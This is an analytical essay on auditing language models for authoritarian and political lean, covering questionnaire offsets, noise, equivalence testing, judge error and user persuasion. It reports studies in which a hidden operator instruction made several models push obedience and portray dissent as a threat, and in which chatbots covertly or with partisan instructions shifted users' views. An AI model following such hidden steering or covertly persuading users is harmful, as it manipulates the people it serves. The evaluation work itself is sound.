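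The human average is doubtful because of how it was scored, as well as its age. Adorno's team scored the six options 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, so 3.84 was slightly below the middle of their scale. Scoring the models the same way would add a point to every answer that agrees, which would raise Claude's English average by at most 0.3. Llama 4 Maverick's Mandarin average of 3.86 looks almost identical to the old human average, but it would rise to at least 4.15.

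All eight models scored higher in Mandarin than in English, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them. Piedrahita and colleagues write that the averages stayed below the middle of the scale in both languages, but Llama's Mandarin result is an exception.

The size of the shift varied between statements, which a single language offset would hide. Llama's agreement that insults to honour always deserve punishment rose from 1.33 to 3.00, while its agreement that the country needs a few devoted leaders stayed at 4.00. Claude's agreement that the country needs such leaders fell slightly, from 2.00 to 1.67, but its agreement that young people need strict discipline rose from 2.67 to 4.00.

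Native speakers checked the translations, but a translated statement can still be easier to agree with than the original. Even if the change in the model's answers is real, its offset from the local public may not have changed, because Mandarin speakers may also score higher than English speakers. The study has no recent human answers in either language, so this can't be checked.

In the second part of the study, Piedrahita and colleagues asked the models 39 questions about each of 197 national leaders, covering approval, policy, emotions and character. They converted the answers to a scale from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable) and compared leaders of democratic and authoritarian states. Averaging their results over the eight models gives the following scores.

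| | English | Mandarin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of authoritarian states | −0.07 | +0.10 | +0.17 |
| Leaders of democratic states | +0.11 | +0.21 | +0.10 |
| Democratic minus authoritarian | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.06 |

The models rated authoritarian leaders more favourably in Mandarin, but more than half of that increase also appeared in their ratings of democratic leaders. A general tendency to rate leaders more favourably could explain the shared part. The remaining 0.06 is better evidence of a change specific to authoritarian leaders, because subtracting the shared part removes any tendency that affects both groups equally.

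The change also varied between models. The difference between democratic and authoritarian leaders shrank from 0.19 to 0.04 for Ministral 8B but grew slightly for Gemini and Grok. Claude and Grok refused many questions, so their figures are less reliable.

In the third part, the models named role models for 222 nationalities. In English, 38 percent of the names were political figures, and a judge classified 36 percent of those figures as authoritarian, or about 14 percent of all names. In Mandarin, authoritarian political figures made up 19 percent of all names. About half of the increase came from the models naming more politicians of any kind.

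Piedrahita and colleagues interpret the authoritarian names as a hidden bias. But "Who is a Libyan role model?" can mean either "Whom do you admire?" or "Whom do Libyans admire?", and only the first is about the model's own stance. For countries under authoritarian rule, 67 percent of the political names were authoritarian, which might be because the models were listing locally famous leaders. When the team told three models that a role model is someone who benefits society, authoritarian names became less common but didn't disappear. The ambiguity explains some of the result, but probably not all of it.

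### Changing the instructions

An auditor can avoid choosing a human population for comparison by comparing a model with itself. Einwiller and colleagues repeated their tests after adding a hidden instruction to support established authorities, normalise obedience and portray dissent as a threat. The difference between the two conditions doesn't depend on any human mean, and any answering habit that the instruction leaves unchanged cancels out.

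On a scale from −1 to +1, Gemini 3 Flash's free-text answers moved 0.98 towards authority and Grok 4.1 Fast's moved 0.90. YandexGPT 5 Lite didn't change. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved slightly away from authority, by 0.04, and its refusals to choose an option rose from 17 to 67 percent. In some of those replies, it openly rejected the hidden instruction.

Einwiller and colleagues report an increase in 15 of the 17 models, but the increases differ greatly in size. GPT-5 mini's free-text answers moved by only 0.03, about 1.5 percent of the scale, and this shift was statistically significant because the test included more than 3,000 answers. GPT-5 mini moved ten times as far when it chose an option, and its realistic replies also became much more authoritarian, so the free-text result alone would have understated the instruction's effect.

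Gemini's result also shows that a default score is a poor guide to what an operator can get a model to do. Gemini had the lowest rate of the models discussed above when it chose options without the hidden instruction, but with the instruction it moved further towards authority than any other model in free text and in the vignettes.

Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos found that personas shifted models' scores substantially. When told to answer as an extremely conservative American, the models scored higher on right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) than people with such views do. They scored lower than those people on left-wing authoritarianism, a separate construct that includes support for censorship and for aggression against existing hierarchies. These errors in imitating a group can coexist with low RWA scores in neutral conditions, because a model may reject authority by default and still exaggerate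 how much conservatives favour it.

### Which errors each design can separate

None of these audits measures all three kinds of error. The table compares their main tests.

| Test | Reference point | Repeats | Protection against a habit of agreeing | What item-specific error would require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos, RWA scale | Human sample | Several runs at two temperatures | Reverse-keyed items | Human averages for each item |
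| Einwiller and colleagues, questionnaires | Zero agreement | Ten runs | Reverse-keyed items on 11 of 15 questionnaires | Human averages for each item |
| Einwiller and colleagues, realistic requests | Zero authoritarian replies | One reply to each of 1,000 requests | No statement to agree with | Human replies and repeated runs |
| Piedrahita and colleagues, F-scale | Middle of the scale and a 1950s average | Three runs at temperature zero | None | Human averages for each item |
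| Piedrahita and colleagues, leaders | Democratic against authoritarian leaders | One run | Cancels if equal for both groups | Human ratings of the same leaders and repeated runs |

The missing human averages are the easiest gap to fill, because *SimBench* already includes human answers to a 22-question RWA scale. With those answers and ten runs per item, an auditor could calculate the offset, the variance of the item deviations and the noise for any model in *AuAu*. The result would still depend on whether the statements mean the same thing to models as to people, which more runs cannot establish.

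### What questionnaire scores predict

An offset on a questionnaire would matter more if it predicted how a model treats its users. Einwiller and colleagues tested whether it does by correlating, across 14 models, the rates from each method with the rates on realistic requests.

| Method | Median correlation with realistic replies | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option | 0.01 | −0.47 to 0.61 |
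| Vignettes | 0.56 | −0.05 to 0.86 |
| Free-text answers | 0.65 | 0.02 to 0.91 |

The options the models chose had essentially no relation to their realistic behaviour, even though reversing the order of the options barely changed the ranking of the models' rates. A questionnaire can therefore rank models almost identically twice without predicting what they will write. The interval is wide enough to allow a moderate relation, but the result agrees with what Jung and colleagues found on sexism, racism and morality. Other auditors have combined the RWA scale with survey questions about democracy and hierarchy, but closed questions alone don't show whether the scores carry over to ordinary use.

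Free-text answers did better, but this depends heavily on three models. GigaChat, Grok and EuroLLM had the highest rates in free text and the highest rates of submission in realistic replies, where submission was the most common of the three attitudes. Across all 14 models, the published free-text rates correlate at 0.65 with those submission rates, the same as the overall figure. Among the other 11 models, the correlation is only 0.07.

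Free-text answers may still be informative about the other 11 models. Those models' submission rates on realistic requests range only from 0.3 to 2.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. With 1,000 requests per model and an imperfect judge, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 points. Most of the differences between these models could therefore be noise, which no questionnaire could predict. Ranking them would take several thousand requests per model.

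Einwiller and colleagues also tried to predict each model's rate in the realistic tests from the other three methods combined, using a formula fitted to the remaining models. The predictions were typically off by 1.3 percentage points. Since the actual rates ranged from about 1 to 7.7 percent, they conclude that questionnaires and vignettes can't replace realistic tests when precision matters.

The size of a questionnaire score is even less informative than its rank. GigaChat's free-text rate was 79 percent and Grok's was 52 percent, but submission appeared in only 4 percent of GigaChat's realistic replies and 7.5 percent of Grok's. A free-text questionnaire could reasonably lead an auditor to examine both models more closely, but it would not have shown which model's users were more likely to read an authoritarian reply.

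## Which error matters for which alignment claim

Suppose a thousand people each asked Model A about one of the six example statements, chosen at random. Their answers would average about 0.8 points below the public's, with a margin of error of only 0.03, because averaging a thousand answers removes most of the noise but leaves the offset. If they asked Model B, the average gap would be close to zero. But those who asked about punishment would get answers 0.83 points harsher than the public's on average, and 0.9 points harsher on item 3. Each person would also see only a single answer, with all its noise.

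Whether an error matters therefore depends on the claim. The table covers five common ones.

| Claim | Averages out | Cancels in the comparison | Survives | Would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model leans for or against authority relative to a public | Noise, over runs, wordings and judges | A habit of agreeing, if the items are balanced | Other answering habits, errors shared by all judges, a poor human sample | An offset inside a margin set in advance, or one that disappears with balanced items or a better sample |
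| Model A is closer than Model B to that public | Noise, after a correction | Very little, because closeness is a distance | Shared errors, choice of public, choice of distance | A reversed order under another reasonable public or distance |
| Training moved the stance | Noise | The human mean, and any habit that training left alone | Habits, refusals or judges that changed along with the model | A shift that a changed habit explains |
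| The model treats one issue fairly | Noise, but over fewer questions | Errors that affect both sides of the issue equally | Item-specific error on that issue | Unequal replies to matched requests |
| A single user will get a consistent answer | Nothing | The offset | Noise | Different answers to ordinary rewordings |

### Showing that a model is neutral

To claim that a model leans, an auditor needs an offset that is large compared with its standard error. The claim that a model is neutral is harder to support, because a small audit may find no significant offset even when the model leans. Model B's six gaps gave a p-value of exactly 1, yet they were compatible with a general lean of almost one point in either direction. Very large audits have the reverse problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own processing, had more than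 eleven thousand paired trials, enough for a negligible effect to be statistically significant.

An equivalence test shifts the burden of proof. Before seeing any data, the auditor chooses a margin Δ, the smallest offset that would matter in practice. The test then starts from the assumption that the model does lean by at least that much:

H₀: |b| ≥ Δ

H₁: |b| < Δ

The auditor runs two one-sided tests, one to reject an offset of −Δ or lower and one to reject an offset of +Δ or higher, and both have to succeed. At the 5 percent level, this is the same as checking whether the 90 percent interval for the offset lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ.

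*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), a study of software that adjusts sound, used an equivalence margin of 0.25 points on a five-point scale. Two systems differed by 0.115 points, with a 90 percent interval from 0.002 to 0.229. The systems count as equivalent because the whole interval lies within the margin, even though it excludes zero.

The next table applies the same margin to the invented models. The third is the one with an offset of −0.05 and no item deviations. For Model B, the estimated offset is exactly zero, and the first two designs include the wording components used earlier.

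| Case | 90 percent interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third model, 600 answers | −0.08 to −0.02 | Significant | Passes |
| Model B on these six items, one wording, ten runs | −0.33 to +0.33 | Not significant | Fails |
| Model B on these six items, five wordings, two runs | −0.18 to +0.18 | Not significant | Passes |
| Model B on all items like these six, without noise | −0.75 to +0.75 | Not significant | Fails |

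The ordinary test flags only the third model, whose lean is trivial. It can't distinguish the three results for Model B, although only one supports a claim of neutrality. Even if Model B had no general lean, an auditor would need about 115 items as varied as these six to give it an 80 percent chance of passing the last test.

*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and less than human raters typically disagree by. With the variance of opinion assumed for the six items, 0.2 standard deviations would be 0.22 points. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose a margin of 5 percentage points because the differences that mattered there were 30 to 48 points. An auditor of a model's stance on authority could similarly base the margin on a difference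 between countries. Americans average 0.57 points per item above Germans on the nine-point RWA scale, so with a margin of 0.28, a model would count as neutral only if it were less than half as far from its public as those two publics are from each other.

A margin calculated from the results is weaker evidence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats such margins only as statements about which effects the data rule out. They are still worth reporting, because a reader who knows the data exclude any offset above 0.4 can decide whether 0.4 is small.

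Passing the test shows neutrality only on average. Model B passes with five wordings but would fail badly if the auditor tested punishment and obedience separately. The auditor can claim neutrality on every topic only if the model passes a separate test for each one. Even then, if the questionnaire has no reverse-keyed items, a habit of agreeing could be cancelling out a lean.

### Closer than another model

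If a judge is equally harsh towards two models, the error cancels in a claim that one favours authority more than the other, but not in a claim that one is closer to the public.

Suppose one model's stance is 0.3 points below the public's and another's is 0.2 points above it. The second is closer. If the judge adds 0.2 to both, the measured offsets become −0.1 and +0.4, and the first model looks closer. In general, with stances t₁ and t₂ and a shared error h, the difference between the squared offsets is

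(t₁ + h)² − (t₂ + h)² = t₁² − t₂² + 2h(t₁ − t₂)

The last term is zero only if there is no shared error or the two stances are equal.

Changing the population can also change which model is closer to the public. On the nine-point scale, the German mean is about 4.15 and the American mean about 4.7. A model that scores 4.3 is closer to the German mean than one that scores 4.7, but further from the American mean. The second model favours authority more than the first whichever population the auditor chooses.

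The claim that one model is closer to the public than another also needs a definition of distance. Models A and B have the same average squared gap, but B is closer on the offset and A is slightly closer on the average absolute gap. Noise can also change which model looks closer. If two models had identical typical scores but noise variances of 0.25 and 0.50, the noisier one would look further from the public in a single run unless the auditor corrected for the noise.

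### Errors that models share

Averaging over several models seems a natural way to get rid of their individual errors, whether the auditor uses them as judges or wants a picture of AI systems in general. It works only as far as the errors are independent. If M models' errors on a question each have variance s², and any two of them correlate at ρ, the average has an error variance of

s²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

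With a correlation of 0.6, sixteen models reduce the variance by only 37.5 percent, and no number of models could reduce it by more than 40 percent.

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, found a case where combining models often made the results worse. They had 16 models rate seven aspects of teaching from transcripts of American fourth- and fifth-grade maths lessons. They compared the ratings with those of trained experts and with each teacher's value-added score, which estimates how much more the pupils learned over the year than their earlier results predicted. The models' ratings correlated more strongly with one another than with the experts' ratings.

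Hardy and Kim tried two ways of combining the models' ratings. One gave more weight to models that had done well on a test of teaching knowledge, and the other kept only the ratings on which three models agreed. Neither improved the match between the ratings and what pupils learned, and both often worsened it, especially for ratings of how teachers corrected pupils' mistakes and managed behaviour. Hardy and Kim suggest that agreement may pick out cases where the models rely on the same faulty idea of good teaching.

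They also split the variation in squared error into components. The choice of model accounted for 7 percent and the choice of prompt for 2 percent. Components in which a model's error depended on the transcript, task or prompt added up to roughly another 40 percent, so the models don't share all of the remaining variation. A second analysis, which kept the sign of each error, gives better evidence of shared error. The proportion of variation belonging to particular combinations of task and transcript was substantially higher in that analysis, so the models tended to err in the same direction on the same case, even when the sizes of their errors differed.

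The analogy with authority has limits. Hardy and Kim compared how raters ranked lessons, so their result concerns something like item-specific error rather than offset, and value-added scores are noisy. Still, the result is a reason for caution about agreement between judges. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests whether models treat opposing political requests equally. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of their even-handedness verdicts, against 85 percent for human graders in a similar comparison. This is good evidence of low noise between the judges but weak evidence that they were right, since models trained on similar text may miss the same things.

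Shared error can also hide a lean when other models are the reference point. *Relative Bias* (2025) tests whether a model differs from a group of other models by more than a margin based on how much that group varies. If every model in the group leaned 0.8 points away from authority, another model with the same lean would pass.

Models don't always lean the same way. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), a summary of reporting by TechCrunch, describes a study that told two models to name one candidate in nearly 500 American races. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 percent. Their average would be about 47 percent Republican, which is misleadingly balanced, like Model B's offset of zero.

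### Before and after training

A developer who claims that training moved a model's stance can compare two versions on the same items. The human mean cancels, so it no longer matters which public the auditor would have chosen. The balanced-scale correction then applies to the changes in stance (Δt) and in the habit of agreeing (Δh):

change on ordinary items = Δt + Δh

change on reverse-keyed items = Δt − Δh

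If the habit is the same in both versions, Δh is zero and the habit cancels, even on a questionnaire without reverse-keyed items. Quirks of individual questions also cancel, as long as training didn't alter them. The noise from the two versions adds up instead, so the difference between two offsets with standard errors of 0.06 each has a standard error of 0.09.

Training can easily change a model's habit of agreeing with items. Suppose scores rise by 0.5 on the ordinary items and, after reverse-scoring, fall by 0.1 on the reverse-keyed ones. The stance has then moved by 0.2 and the habit by 0.3. An auditor who used only ordinary items would report a stance shift of 0.5, which is 2.5 times the actual shift.

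Anthropic says that since early 2024 it has trained Claude models to provide information on controversial subjects without taking sides. This might produce more refusals or more neutral answers, whatever the model's lean. Anthropic says it has also trained the models to acknowledge the importance of traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views. That might change a model's answers on tradition but not on punishment, in which case the item-specific errors would no longer cancel either.

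A pull towards the middle of the scale is especially easy to mistake for a change in stance. If training halved the distance between each of Model A's scores and 3, an auditor might report that the model had become 0.35 points more favourable to authority. The auditor could detect the pull by comparing items. The score on item 6 would rise by 0.6, from 1.8 to 2.4, but the score on item 1 would rise by only 0.2, from 2.6 to 2.8. An item that started at 4 would fall to 3.5. A real move towards authority should not lower any score, so an auditor who expects this problem can include statements on which the older version scored above 3.

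Refusals can lead an auditor to compare models on different sets of questions. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) used instructions instead of training to make liberal, conservative and neutral versions of GPT-3.5. On a political questionnaire, the neutral version declined to take a stance on 76 percent of the questions, the conservative one on 6 percent and the liberal one on none. The instructions changed both the model's stance and its willingness to state one. Averaging scores over only the answered questions would therefore have compared the neutral version's answers to about a quarter of the questionnaire with the other versions' answers to all or nearly all of it.

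OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) makes a claim of this type. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (extreme bias), the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than earlier ones. All the models answered the same prompts, so errors they share should largely cancel. But OpenAI counts five kinds of bias, one of which is stating political opinions as the model's own, and a model can improve on that one by stating fewer opinions without changing which way they lean. The percentage is also hard to interpret because even OpenAI's reference replies, written to illustrate its standard, don't score zero. If they scored 0.05 (an invented figure), a 30 percent fall from GPT-4o's 0.107 would remove more than half of the bias above that level.

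### Fairness on one issue

A claim about policing depends on the model's average gap on the policing items, which is its offset over the whole questionnaire plus the average item deviation for those items. The offset alone is nearly irrelevant. More runs won't reduce this gap, and adding questions on other topics only makes it harder to see.

Anthropic tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics. The requests in each pair were for the same thing from opposing political sides, such as a persuasive essay for and against a policy. A model graded whether the two replies were equally helpful and well argued. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66.

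These scores weight every pair equally, so a model that failed all nine pairs on policing and passed every other pair would score 99.3 percent. A score of 95 percent allows up to 67 failed pairs, enough to fail seven topics completely. Nothing suggests that the failures were this concentrated, but the overall score can't rule it out, so a claim about a single issue needs results for that issue.

Nine pairs are too few to support a claim that a model is even-handed on policing. A model that treated the two sides equally in only 72 percent of policing requests would still pass all nine about once in twenty attempts. An auditor interested in policing would need many more pairs on topics such as stops, protests and complaints against officers, and the results would be weak evidence about sentencing.

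### One user, one answer

A claim that a model is consistent can be tested without comparing the model's answers to the human mean. A model that always rejected obedience in the strongest terms would be perfectly consistent, however far its answers were from the public's.

An audit can measure a model's average offset precisely even when individual users get widely varying answers. With the invented variance components used earlier, running five wordings twice gives the offset on the six items a standard error of 0.11, but a single answer to a user's own wording has a standard deviation of 0.61 around the model's typical score on that item. The difference between the answers two users get to the same question would have a standard deviation of 0.86, which is larger than Model A's offset.

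Wording may not vary randomly across users, because people with different politics phrase questions differently. OpenAI wrote five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Its models stayed close to OpenAI's standard on neutral or slightly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones. Strongly charged liberal questions had the largest effect.

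Suppose a model's replies moved 0.3 points towards authority when conservatives asked and 0.3 points away when liberals did. An auditor who averaged over both groups' wordings would find no offset and might report the differences as noise, even though each group regularly got replies that leaned towards its own views. To test a claim of consistency, the auditor should take wordings from the people who will use the model and report, separately for each group, how often the answer switches between favouring and opposing authority.

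### How far a consistent lean moves users

Many people would regard a model's lean as a minor fault if it didn't affect anyone's opinions. Experiments on whether it affects them seem at first to give conflicting results.

Fisher and colleagues had 299 Americans each talk to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Participants did not know what instructions their version had been given. They first discussed two obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative version reduced support among both Democrats and Republicans compared with the neutral version. In the statistical model, it multiplied the odds of a larger conservative shift by about four. The liberal version had no more effect on these topics than the neutral version, possibly because the neutral version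 had already moved both parties in a liberal direction.

In a second task, participants divided a city's budget and asked the model for feedback. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. Participants who noticed the bias were still influenced by it.

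*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. The study assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions: a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, an unmodified chatbot, or an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes/no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

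If opinions on the six items vary as much as assumed, those effects would be about 0.04 and 0.39 points on the five-point scale. A model whose answers are 0.8 points from the public's might therefore move its users' opinions by 0.04 points in everyday use, a twentieth of that distance.

The two studies are consistent if the effect depends mainly on whether the conversation is about the issue. Fisher's participants had to discuss the topic, usually knew little about it, and reported their opinions immediately afterwards. In the budget task, 48 percent asked for the model's opinion. Velez and colleagues let the topic arise naturally, and they conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger because a chatbot can't force people into a debate. Fisher's models also had explicit partisan instructions, so their lean was probably stronger than the default lean of most models that auditors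 test.

Large effects also fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI moved opinions by 12.9 percentage points immediately after a conversation, but only 1.9 points remained when the researchers followed up in September 2026.

Usage data suggest that few real conversations resemble Fisher's budget task. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75 percent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues in one week before the elections, and that about 0.01 percent included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. But Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people were much more likely to ask for help with such decisions in lower-profile contests, including judicial races and ballot measures. Voters have little other information about these contests, as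 with Fisher's topics, and judges and sentencing rules are closely related to authority.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power found in studies has not appeared in the real world. This is a fair objection to predictions of dramatic effects, but a shift of 1 percentage point across a whole electorate would be very hard to notice. The lack of visible persuasion therefore doesn't prove that the effect is negligible, just as a nonsignificant offset doesn't prove that a model is neutral.

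The covert chatbot argued against each person's view, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions. A consistent lean towards authority would push everyone the same way, so its small effects would add up across users, while noise would push some users one way and some the other. The evidence so far therefore supports modest concern about a lean in models that very many people use, and more concern where people ask a model to help them decide.

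### Noise first or validity first

Researchers disagree about which errors deserve attention first. Kahneman and his co-authors treat noise as no less important than bias. There is also a practical reason to start with noise, since an auditor can measure it without deciding which public or whose values a model should match. In Messing's ideology ratings, the usual intervals missed more often than not, so people debating what one result meant could easily have been debating an effect of the choice of judge.

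Others first ask whether the score measures anything important. Hardy and Kim found that models whose ratings matched the experts' more closely did not match what pupils learned correspondingly better, and in many cases matched it worse. Reducing noise would have made these ratings more repeatable but no more useful. Jung's team raised a similar doubt about questionnaires.

The claims in the table differ in how much they depend on validity. Checking a claim only that users get the same answer to the same question is almost entirely a matter of measuring noise. For the claim that a model favours authority, it still makes sense to measure noise first because that is cheaper, but once the interval is narrow, the money for another thousand runs would be better spent on a representative human sample or a test of behaviour.

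### Whether matching a public is alignment

A model with every error reduced to zero would answer exactly like the average member of a public. Some researchers regard closeness to the public as a goal. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes OpinionQA, a tool that compares models with American opinion polls. Shibani Santurkar, the OpinionQA study's first author, says that some models often express the dominant view of certain groups and underrepresent others, and that "they should be more closely aligned." The argument is strongest for models that stand in for people, as in simulated surveys, where any gap is an error by definition. It also applies to some extent to assistants, because a few companies' training choices would otherwise decide which views millions of people hear.

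But a public can be wrong. People who score high on right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) are more prejudiced against outsiders on average, so a model that matched a more authoritarian public more closely might treat outsiders worse. Publics also change and differ from one another, so the same model could become misaligned after an election or when used in another country. And if half of a country answered 1 on a question about policing and the other half answered 5, a model that answered 3 would have a gap of zero even though nobody gave that answer.

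OpenAI grades replies against its own standard of objectivity, and Anthropic checks whether opposing requests get equal treatment. Neither company uses public opinion as the target, and Anthropic's account mentions it only as a possible way to decide how much each topic should count. A model that volunteered the average American's opinions on obedience and punishment would have no offset from the public, but OpenAI would count it as biased for stating political opinions as its own.

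The companies' results look better than those of outside tests. OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's replies show signs of political bias, but most replies have nothing to do with politics. If 5.75 percent were political, as in American conversations with Claude, up to about 0.17 percent of the political replies could be biased, which is still low. By contrast, *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds* (Wulfsohn, 2026) reports a Washington Post test in which ChatGPT leaned left 80 percent of the time.

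Such results can both be correct, because the rate of biased replies in ordinary traffic is a different quantity from the lean on chosen political questions. Outside tests can also rule out the behaviour the companies want. The study of midterm candidates told models not to hedge or list both sides, and OpenAI objected that this test, which used its developer interface, didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The objection is reasonable for typical users, but it doesn't explain why GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts when it had to choose.

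Andrew Hall, a political economist, and two co-authors use another reference point, the slant that users perceive. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral and more trusted. An advantage of this measure is that it relies on the people whom the replies might affect. But users judge slant from their own position, and a model could earn their trust by telling each of them what they want to hear. OpenAI's charged questions are meant to detect that inconsistency.

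A test of equal treatment compares a model's replies to two opposing requests, so it misses any lean the replies share. This matters particularly for authority. Suppose a model urges both left-wing and right-wing protesters to go home when the police tell them to. It would score perfectly on even-handedness, although it favours obedience every time. Comparing its answers with the public's could detect that lean, but people would still have to decide whether it is a fault.
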